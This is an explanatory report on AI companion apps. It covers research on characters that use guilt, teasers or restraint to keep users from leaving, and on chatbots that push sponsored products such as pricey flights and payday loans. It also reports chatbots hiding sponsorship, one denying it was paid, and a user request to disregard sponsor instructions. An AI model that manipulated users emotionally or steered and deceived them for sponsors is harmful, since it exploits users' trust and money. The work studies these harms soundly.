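People often say goodbye to a companion before closing the app, as they would to a friend. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues found goodbyes in about 11% to 20% of conversations, depending on the data set. On some apps, the share rose to more than half after longer conversations, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

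A user who says goodbye also signals to the operator's software that they are about to leave, while there is still time to reply. De Freitas told the Gazette that a company that earns money from engagement would be tempted to use that moment. The researchers therefore checked how popular apps respond to goodbyes, then ran experiments to test whether those responses keep people talking.

### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

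The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. The researchers exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, sent an ordinary goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats would not affect the replies. The researchers call these "real farewells" in their abstract, but they wrote the goodbyes themselves.

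Two of the researchers sorted the replies separately, agreed on nearly all of them, and identified six manipulative tactics. This table uses simplified names for the tactics. The examples come from the Gazette, except the one for ignoring the goodbye, which is invented.

| Tactic | What the character does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
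| Plea | Claims that the user's absence will hurt it | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Demand | Presses the user to answer a question | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Teaser | Hints at something the user would miss | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user may not leave | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring | Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | "So what did your sister say next?" | 3% |

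The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. Flourish had none. The average was 37.4% for the other five apps and 31% for all six. De Freitas and colleagues reported 43% in an earlier abstract of the 2025 paper, but their detailed results support 37.4%. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarizes the research for an August 2026 talk, gives the figure as "over one-third".

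Most conversations do not include a goodbye. If the audit's average applied to ordinary use, roughly 4% to 7% of conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. Someone who talked to a companion once a day would get one or two such replies a month, and more if their conversations were long.

The total also combines very mild replies with alarming ones. Protests like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say, were the most common tactic. In about 5% of all replies from the five apps, the character tried to hold the user back.

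The researchers finished the audit by May 2025, and operators may have changed their models since then. That November, Rauh and colleagues tested five companion apps, including Replika, the only app in both audits. Most characters still objected to a researcher's plan to cancel and delete the app.

### An experiment with 1,161 adults

To measure the effect of these messages, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion called Jessie using OpenAI's GPT-4. In May 2025 they paid US adults $3 each to chat with it for 15 minutes. They excluded 17 people who failed a simple comprehension question, which left 1,161 participants.

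After the 15 minutes, participants chose one of three goodbyes to send. They had been told they could leave after Jessie's reply or chat for as long as they wanted, although the software stopped them after another ten minutes. Jessie replied with a randomly chosen message, either a neutral goodbye wishing the participant a calm and peaceful day or a line using one of five tactics from the audit. The researchers did not test replies that ignored the goodbye.

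All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. The teaser, which the researchers call a "fear of missing out" message, had the strongest effect. Jessie agreed that the participant could go but said it wanted "to say one more thing" first. People who got this reply sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye, and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16.

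The headline claim that manipulative farewells increase engagement "up to 14 times" comes from comparing a "one more thing" teaser with a neutral goodbye. The number is high mainly because hardly anyone answered the neutral goodbye. The teaser kept people in the chat for an average of 82 seconds more, and their extra messages were about five words long. The comparison may also favor the teaser, since people probably had to reply to find out what the "one more thing" was, whereas the neutral goodbye gave them nothing to answer.

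The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, so many of the messages counted as engagement were further attempts to leave. About 43% of participants answered politely, 31% continued out of curiosity and 15% objected. Everyone in the teaser group was curious. Restraint drew the most objections, from about a third of those who continued, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?"

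Some participants tried to spare Jessie's feelings. When Jessie asked, "Don't I matter to you at all?", one reassured it and still said goodbye. Jessie had evidently sent more pleas after its first reply, so in some conversations the participants' extra messages were responses to more than the one line the researchers meant to test.

### Curiosity and anger

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and pleased they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect happens because something else, such as a feeling, changes.

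Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer and wrote more after the teaser. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, probably because angry people sent a quick retort and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects.

The enjoyment result weakens the companies' defense that people talk longer because they enjoy it. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants rated their feelings afterwards and the researchers did not control them directly. But a later experiment found that the teaser made people more curious without making them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

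That June 2025 experiment compared the teaser with a neutral goodbye among 1,160 adults from a nationally representative US sample. Some had talked to the companion for 5 minutes and others for 15. The teaser worked equally well in both groups, so it doesn't seem to depend on a relationship. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel immune.

Fifteen minutes is still short compared with months of daily use. A teaser might become less effective if the user hears one every evening and the secret is always dull. Guilt might become more effective, because people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they have just met, and the researchers had not expected guilt to affect strangers much.

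*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives some reason to think that what companions say when users try to leave does affect people in longer relationships. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. One decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Another told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did. She came to think that it might need company more than she did.

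A sample of 16 people, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, can't show how many users feel this way. But it suggests that the experiments could underestimate the effect of a plea from a companion the user has talked to for months.

### Whether annoyed users restrain companies

After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit. Other participants called the chatbot clingy or possessive, and one compared it to a former partner who had threatened suicide. This made De Freitas and colleagues wonder whether such messages might hurt the companies that use them.

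They asked 1,137 adults to imagine using a fictional companion app. Each person read a short exchange in which a user said goodbye and the character replied with one of the five tactics or with "Okay. That's all for now." Participants rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticize it to others. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the experiment with Jessie. The last two come from this one and use a scale of 0 to 100.

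| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit | Intention to criticize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Teaser | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Demand | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Protest | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Plea | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

Restraint and pleas caused the strongest backlash. They also made people more likely to hold the company legally liable and to think it deserved to be sued. Protests made people slightly more likely to hold the company liable, but not to think it deserved to be sued. The teaser had no clear effect on any of the four ratings, even though it kept people talking the longest.

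These ratings are a weak guide to what users would do. People read about an imaginary app, and even the neutral reply scored 46 for quitting. That reply was rather curt, so it may have put some people off and made the teaser look more harmless by comparison than it is.

Even a small backlash could matter to a company. The free user of Maya's app chats for half an hour a day and brings in 45 cents a month from advertising. If a teaser added 82 seconds to that user's chat every day, advertising income would rise by less than 5%, or about 2 cents a month. But if the teaser also pushed monthly churn from 20% to 21%, the operator would lose the entire gain because more users would leave early. A plea adds only 26 seconds, so an even smaller rise in churn would make it unprofitable.

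A company worried about losing users therefore has a good commercial reason to stop its characters from begging or grabbing, but much less reason to give up teasers. De Freitas advised companies to reconsider these tactics or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". A company that took the second option would spare users the most unpleasant messages but still expose them to teasers, the most effective kind.

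Users might learn to resist teasers. The HBS AI Institute reports a newer finding by De Freitas's team that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they believe someone is trying to manipulate them. But they have to notice the attempt first, and De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" it in a teaser. This may be a little too strong, because participants in the backlash experiment rated the teaser as more manipulative than the neutral reply, although they didn't hold it against the company.

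De Freitas expects companies to follow their incentives unless consumers learn of the manipulation and leave. He told Karpas that regulators may therefore want to define which kinds of imperceptible influence are acceptable.

### Whether anyone intended the messages

The audit recorded what the characters wrote but could not show why they wrote it. A developer might have told them to discourage users from leaving, or training for engagement might have favored replies that did so. The model might also have learned to do this from fiction and role-play, without anyone at the company intending it. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open and do not know whether the apps' designers realize how common the messages are.

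Fiction is a plausible source of these manipulative replies. Lovers in novels often beg each other to stay, and a character who grabs the user's arm is clearly acting out a scene. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which users had probably written to be jealous or dramatic. But this can't explain all of the manipulation. Character.AI has a similar catalogue, yet its rate of manipulative replies was less than half that of the other two. On Replika, the researchers made new profiles instead of choosing from a catalogue, and nearly a third of the replies were still manipulative.

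In the most disturbing case Chen and Hiniker report, the chatbot's behavior probably came from fiction. A woman had a relationship on Character.AI with a user-made character based on a mentally ill figure in a book. She didn't know the book, and the character seemed like a gentleman at first. It later became possessive, and when she wanted to break up, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she is now scared to try another AI relationship.

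Chatbots that weren't made by companion companies can also send needy messages. Another participant's companion ran on ChatGPT. When he said he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. His description of the character may have encouraged this reply.

The mix of tactics in the audit also gives some reason to doubt that companies planned it. Pleas were more common than teasers, even though pleas held people for the shortest time and caused nearly the strongest backlash. A company that had tested its farewells on new users would probably have used teasers more often than pleas, although pleas may work better on people who are already attached.

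Training for engagement may not explain why companions send manipulative replies when users try to leave. Chai has openly trained its models to keep sessions going, yet of the five apps that gave such replies, it had the lowest rate. The researchers reached Chai through its API, a connection for other software, so the app itself may behave differently.

Some researchers claim more about companies' intentions than this evidence supports. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but chats and interviews can show only that the characters try to keep users from leaving, not that they were designed to. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from Trinity College Dublin, infers a "likely intention" to maximize engagement from dark patterns and human-like features in five apps. That inference is more convincing for a daily reward,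 which someone had to build, than for messages generated by a model.

In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) accept that a model can produce manipulative replies without anyone intending it, but argue that differences between platforms point to the companies' design choices. The 200 replies from Flourish support this argument because they show that a company can offer a companion that lets users leave, though this may be easier for Flourish than for an app with many fictional lovers and villains.

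Operators also control whether companions can contact absent users and when users must pay to keep talking. While one of Chen and Hiniker's participants was visiting her boyfriend, she got notifications from her AI companion asking where she was and why she was with someone else. A model may have written the questions, but the company chose to let characters contact absent users. On another app, BIMOBIMO, a participant's AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments. She used up her free messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more. The company could profit from these arguments whether or not it had planned them.

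An operator that didn't intend these messages can still detect them by running the researchers' test. Fixing them may be harder, since Joshi and colleagues point out that attempts to correct a model's behavior do not always succeed. But if a company's own tests show that a farewell message delays people who want to leave, and the company keeps it because it increases engagement, the effect is intentional even if the model first learned the message from fiction.

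## How a chatbot can steer users for advertisers and other sponsors

A companion that can persuade someone to stay for another minute might also persuade them to buy something, and its operator could charge another company for that influence. Suppose a user has told Maya about sleeping badly after night shifts. The operator could make money from a mattress company in three ways:

- It could show a labeled advertisement for a mattress below Maya's reply.
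- It could use the conversation to target advertising elsewhere, so that the mattress turns up in the user's social media feed the next morning.
- It could have Maya recommend the mattress in the reply, as a sponsored recommendation.

A labeled advertisement doesn't change the chatbot's answer, and the user can see that someone is selling something. Ads shown outside the chat don't change the answer either, but they exploit what the user confided. A sponsored recommendation changes the chatbot's advice and may look exactly like ordinary advice.

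### What the major services do

OpenAI has sold advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI shows ads only on the Free and Go plans, and not to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. The ads normally appear below the reply. A newer visual format can also appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, as an illustration in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows.

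OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. People who decline personalization still get ads based on the current topic and a few details such as general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Free users can opt out of all ads, but then they get fewer messages a day.

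OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*, the company also says on its help pages that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" replies and receive only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI also argues that advertising pays for a better free service.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares the official documents of several AI services as of May 2026. The table summarizes the findings for the services other than ChatGPT.

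| Service | The company's stated position |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Shows ads below the reply, based on the whole session |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries in search results) | Shows ads above, below and, in some countries, within the summary |
| Meta AI | May use conversations to personalize ads across Meta's services; discloses no paid placement in replies |
| Perplexity (an AI search service) | Shows products for sale, but advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
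| Claude | Has no ads beside conversations, no advertiser influence on replies and no unrequested product placement |

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the strictest policy of these companies. Microsoft's comes closer to mixing ads with replies, because Copilot introduces its ads with an "ad voice", a passage that explains how the product relates to the conversation. When Microsoft announced the feature in 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* pointed out that it would draw on the whole session instead of only the latest message.

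Meta's policy matters most for companions because Meta also hosts companion characters on Instagram and Facebook. The policy covers interactions with "AI at Meta", which probably includes conversations with these characters. Someone who tells a character about a bad night's sleep could then see a mattress ad in another Meta app, even if advertising had no effect on what the character wrote.

Qiu and Mei did not cover dedicated companion apps. Some of these, including Character.AI and HiWaifu, also show ads, but that is not evidence that sponsors influence what the characters write.

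Qiu and Mei know of no working service that has disclosed an auction for placing sponsored content inside replies. An operator could do this without disclosing it, since users can't read the system prompt. So far, the evidence on sponsored recommendations comes from research designs and experiments.

### How a sponsored reply is produced

The simplest method is for the operator to add a sentence like "recommend DriftWell mattresses when relevant" to the system prompt. The model then works the product into its replies. An operator with thousands of advertisers also needs a way to quickly choose one for each message.

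Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LERA*, propose a system for this. Several of them work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, but the system is a research proposal and not a product. For a single ad, it works like this:

1. A language model reads the user's message and sums up what the user wants in a few keywords, such as "tired, night shifts, sleep".
2. Software compares these keywords with a short description of each advertiser, multiplies the similarity by the advertiser's bid per click, and keeps a shortlist of the highest scores.
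3. A language model estimates how well each ad on the shortlist suits the conversation. Having no ad is also an option.
4. Software multiplies each estimate by the bid, and the highest score wins.
5. If an ad wins, the software adds its description to the model's instructions, and the model writes the reply.

The score in the fourth step is:

score = relevance × bid

The no-ad option has a fixed bid of 1. Here is an invented auction for the message about sleeping badly:

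| Option | Relevance | Bid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriftWell mattress | 0.15 | $5 | 0.75 |
| Sleep app | 0.30 | $2 | 0.60 |
| No advertisement | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Food delivery | 0.05 | $3 | 0.15 |

The mattress wins, even though the model rated the sleep app twice as suitable and showing no ad the most suitable. Maya might then answer, "Nights wreck everyone's sleep, you poor thing. Honestly, I'd start with the bed. DriftWell lets you try one for 100 nights."

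For a click, DriftWell pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = $4 instead of its full $5, unless it needed a higher bid to reach the shortlist. Under this rule, advertisers have little reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. The $4 is nearly nine times the 45 cents a month that a free user of Maya's app brings in from ordinary ads. Both numbers are hypothetical, but a difference like this might tempt an operator to sell ads this way.

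Using a language model to judge relevance takes more computing time, but matching on similarity alone makes many mistakes. When Sun and colleagues tested the system with 100 invented advertisers, similarity matching picked the right ad at most 63% of the time, and it did worst when users had ruled out a type of product.

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a working chatbot that personalizes ads using a profile of the user. A model inferred the user's demographics, interests and personality from the chat history. The researchers simulated the ad auction by choosing at random from ten products for each topic. When they ran the system on 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, the chosen product appeared in 433 of the replies.

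An operator can also put ads into a reply without letting them affect the advice. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model writes the whole answer first, and software then inserts ready-made, labeled ads between its parts. The operator can check every ad for false claims beforehand. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or food, so they never see what the user wrote.

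However, operators may find the subtler method more attractive. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared versions of the same reply that differed only in where the ad appeared, and they tended to prefer those in which the ad was harder to notice. An operator that relies only on users' preferences could therefore end up with ads that users don't recognize.

### Models that favored an expensive sponsored flight

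When a chatbot's instructions name a sponsor, its answers depend on how the model weighs the sponsor's interests against the user's. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 23 models from seven families, each playing an assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the models to prioritize certain sponsoring airlines but did not require it.

A simulated customer then asked for help choosing a flight. The model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning setting. They chose the sponsors at random so that an airline's reputation would not affect the results.

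Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed wealthy. The average rate was 64% for customers with signs of wealth and 49% for those with signs of hardship. This could be considerate, since an extra few hundred dollars hurts a poor customer more. It also means that how expensive an option a model recommends can depend on what it infers about the user. The differences for individual models are less certain, because the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer customers as 27% in one place and 0% in another.

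In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen an airline and only wanted to book. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models brought up the sponsored flight, they didn't mention the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average.

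The most worrying test for companion users involved payday loans, short-term loans at very high cost. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders if this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, while the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost never did. A user who tells Maya that they can't pay their mother's care-home fees until payday would be an obvious target for a payday lender.

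A mild suggestion from the operator was enough to get the models to promote a sponsor, and two other wordings of it produced about the same results. The models were doing roughly what the operator asked, so these results should not be read as a sign of greed in the models.

Operators can also use the system prompt to protect users. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. An operator therefore has to test whether such an instruction works on the model it uses.

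### What a user can achieve with a short request

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, running 100 trials per model in each experiment. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. The payday loan result was even starker than before, with the open-weight models promoting a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200.

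The replication also gives reason not to rely too much on exact percentages. Both teams used a language model to classify replies, and the results depend heavily on which model is used. Three different models gave sponsored rates of 47%, 65% and 71% for the same 1,000 replies. The payday loan figures don't have this problem, because Maier and colleagues used a simple keyword search to get them.

They then tested whether customers could change the recommendation by adding one of four short requests to their message. The operator's instructions stayed the same. The table gives the share of trials in which the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

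| Customer's added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

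The request for a table worked best, but the table may not be the only reason. The same request told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which ruled out the sponsored one. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well on the open-weight models. The experiment shows that these models follow a clear rule from the user even when the operator would prefer otherwise, but it leaves open what would happen if a user asked for a table without saying how to choose.

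On GPT-4o, the operator's best attempt to protect the customer was a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer, which cut sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. The customer's request for a table cut them to zero.

Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to make such requests is the strongest remedy they measured. That is plausible for flights, where the model has a list of alternatives with prices to compare. The remedy would help much less in a companion app, because someone telling Maya about a bad week isn't shopping and has no reason to ask for a comparison table. Maya's instructions might also include only one mattress. Maier and colleagues accept that their remedy would not protect the customer in financial distress, who is in no position to compare offers, and think only safety training of the models can help there.

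### Whether people notice and follow sponsored advice

Wu and Maier tested models with simulated customers, so their results don't show whether real people would take the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each participant browsed a real catalog of Kindle books and chose one to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

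When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. Replacing the page with a chatbot that displayed sponsored books first but described them neutrally did not significantly change the share, which was 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

Only 22% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, though most of them could identify a book it had promoted. Labeling the sponsored books and warning people beforehand made no significant difference to what they chose. In another version, the chatbot had instructions to hide its intentions. Fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 15% noticed any bias. An operator concerned about complaints might accept the lower sales to make the bias less noticeable.

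The experiment found no significant differences between the five models it used, which included Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had recommended the expensive flight less often than most models, but that resistance did not carry over to this experiment, perhaps because the instruction to persuade was more explicit and an unwanted book does little harm.

Salvi and colleagues measured whether chatbots could steer people's choices, but not whether this harmed them. They chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the others. Afterwards, participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. People might resist more when choosing a mattress or a loan, which is a bigger decision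 and puts their own money at stake.

To study how people react to ads in everyday tasks, Tang and colleagues asked 179 people to use a chatbot for about half an hour to write a story, plan meals or draft a cover letter. Some got no ads, some got unlabeled ads in the replies, and some got the same ads with a small "Sponsored" link. The participants did not know the study was about advertising.

Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people in each advertising group noticed products or brands in the replies, but many did not recognize them as ads. One person assumed that the chatbot had mentioned the online course providers Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular. About half of those who received labeled ads noticed the label. Two people clicked on it according to a presentation of the published version, *Ads That Talk Back*, but four did according to the earlier draft.

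People who got unlabeled ads from GPT-4o, the better of the two models, rated the chatbot as more helpful and credible than people who got no ads did. Some mistook the product links for references. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ratings are not very precise, but they suggest that an operator could not rely on user satisfaction scores to reveal a problem with hidden advertising.

Participants who noticed the ads mostly complained to the chatbot instead of using the link. One wrote, "Remove the portion about nike, please." GPT-4o usually complied with such requests, but GPT-3.5 often struggled to stop advertising. Another participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it said no. A companion chatbot's user would have the same difficulty finding out, because the software that answers the question also delivers the ads.

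### Whether personal data makes persuasion stronger

Companion chatbot operators know far more about their users than a booking site or a bookshop does. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes sponsored advice more persuasive.

The best-known evidence that personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive comes from a 2025 experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, in which 900 people debated with GPT-4 or with another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that when GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its success rate was 64.4%, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. Because this comparison changes both the persuader and the information, it can't show how much of the advantage came from the personal data.

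Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested personalization more directly, in conversations about political issues. They tailored the model's arguments to people's demographics or initial opinions, using instructions, further training or a reward model. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was small compared with that of changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy.

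Both results could be right. GPT-4 may have won its debates mainly because it argues well, with personal information helping a little. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this research, also reports that large studies found little benefit from personal targeting over strong generic prompts. Personal details may add less when the general argument is already persuasive.

Other experiments don't settle whether personalization makes persuasion more effective. In four studies with 1,788 people, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the recipient's psychological profile, but these were written messages, not conversations. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse in both. If Maya's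 operator has mistaken Leo, a dog, for a child, an offer on school shoes could hurt the sponsor more than it helps.

A chatbot may not need personal data to persuade people. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people faced a fictional decision they knew nothing about, and an AI assistant argued against the experts' recommendation. The results suggest that people are more likely to follow the assistant than the experts, even when the assistant does not tailor its arguments. Few studies have tested personalization. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one that had explicitly done so among those it reviewed.

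Most of these experiments fixed the topic and varied only the argument. Advertisers also use personal data to decide whom to approach and when, which could matter more. An ordinary mattress ad may work very well on someone who has just complained of sleeping badly, and a lender gains most from knowing who is short of money this week. A companion chatbot's records could therefore be valuable to advertisers even though personalized wording brings only small gains.

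### Sponsored advice from an established companion

Nearly all this evidence concerns assistants that people had just started using. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people follow sponsored advice from a companion they have used for months. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) covers a similar subject, but its farewell experiments tested whether a companion can delay someone's departure, not whether it can sell them anything.

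In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier sessions, one had a summary of a long survey about the user, and one had no information about the user. Repeated contact affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, more than personalization did. If the same is true of companion chatbots, the time users spend with one could matter more to a sponsor than a detailed profile of them. But the trial did not test a chatbot working for a sponsor, and it lasted only five days.

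Attachment could also make sponsored advice backfire. One of Tang's participants said that people sometimes just like to talk to AI and "don't want it to shove products down your throats". A user who learned that Maya's sympathy about the night shifts came with a paid recommendation might well feel more betrayed than a customer on a booking site, and cancel their subscription. An operator that earns most of its income from subscriptions would have to weigh that risk against the sponsor's money.

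Sponsors could also pay for subtler influence than a product recommendation. Qiu and Mei describe four levels of commercial influence: naming a product, presenting a whole category favorably, directing people toward an action, and shaping their preferences over time. They define the influence as the difference between what happens with the sponsor's intervention and what would have happened without it. The researchers in the book experiment could easily measure that difference by comparing the persuading chatbot with a neutral one.

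A companion could promote a travel company by talking warmly about weekends away for six months without ever mentioning a brand. The user would see no sponsored sentence, and to detect the influence, an outsider would need to know how the same character would have talked without the sponsor. There is no documented case of a companion operator selling this kind of influence. Qiu and Mei consider it the least understood kind and the hardest to detect.

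## The sale of Character.AI's chat histories in bankruptcy

When a companion chatbot operator runs out of money, its users' conversations are among the assets it can sell. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts.

The company asked to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice it reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer in such a sale gets the assets without most of the seller's debts and legal disputes. Disney opened the bidding at $20 million, but only for a license to some of the technology. For the next month, nobody outside the company knew who might take over the app and its chats.

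The company had good reasons to sell quickly. Each month, it was losing about a third of the amount that the winning bidder eventually offered in cash for the app. If nobody agreed to keep the app running, it would close, and users would lose their characters. But a quick sale left little time to examine what the company had promised those users.

### The privacy policy

Character.AI's privacy policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. A lawyer could reconcile the two statements by distinguishing between selling data and selling the business that holds it, but many users would reasonably have understood the first to mean that nobody could ever buy their chats.

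The company updated the policy on July 1, 2026, while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets", according to a court filing that Smalley describes. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), by the news site anoni.net, reports that a version from August 2025 already let the company "disclose certain information" in a merger or asset sale, though the July update could have broadened that right. The Justice Department's US Trustee asked the company to show what earlier versions had told users about a sale and how it had informed them of changes.

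### The conditions set by the states

On October 14 the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. warned the court and any buyer that a sale would have to meet nine conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, describes several of them:

- The operator must check users' ages effectively.
- It must remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers.
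- It must not train models on chats beyond what users agreed to.
- Users who opt out of advertising uses must be able to do so once for their whole account, instead of separately on each device.

Most of these conditions concern how the app works and would have mattered even without the bankruptcy. The bankruptcy made them urgent because a new owner could reverse changes the old one had made voluntarily. For example, the states feared that a buyer could lift the restrictions on under-18s, according to *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's office.

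Several states had been investigating the company since a 2024 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and said they had found potential privacy and consumer protection violations. The company later settled the lawsuit.

The notice did not bind anyone by itself. The template contract that the company filed for bidders on November 5 included none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Any protection would have to come from a later version of the contract or from the judge.

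### The dispute over a privacy ombudsman

A consumer privacy ombudsman is an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on how a sale would affect customers' privacy and how to limit the harm. The ombudsman cannot block the sale. US bankruptcy law requires one only under certain conditions, which anoni.net sets out:

1. The court looks at the privacy policy that was in force on the day the company filed for bankruptcy.
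2. If that policy prohibits transferring personal information to an unrelated company, a sale has to comply with it, or the court must get an ombudsman's advice and hold a hearing before approving the sale.
3. If the policy allows the transfer, this rule does not require an ombudsman.

The July update mattered because this rule looks to the policy in effect on October 12, 2026, even for people who signed up under an older one. The rule also protects only "personally identifiable information". The law defines this with examples such as names, addresses and phone numbers, so the definition fits a shop's customer list better than a conversation about a family quarrel.

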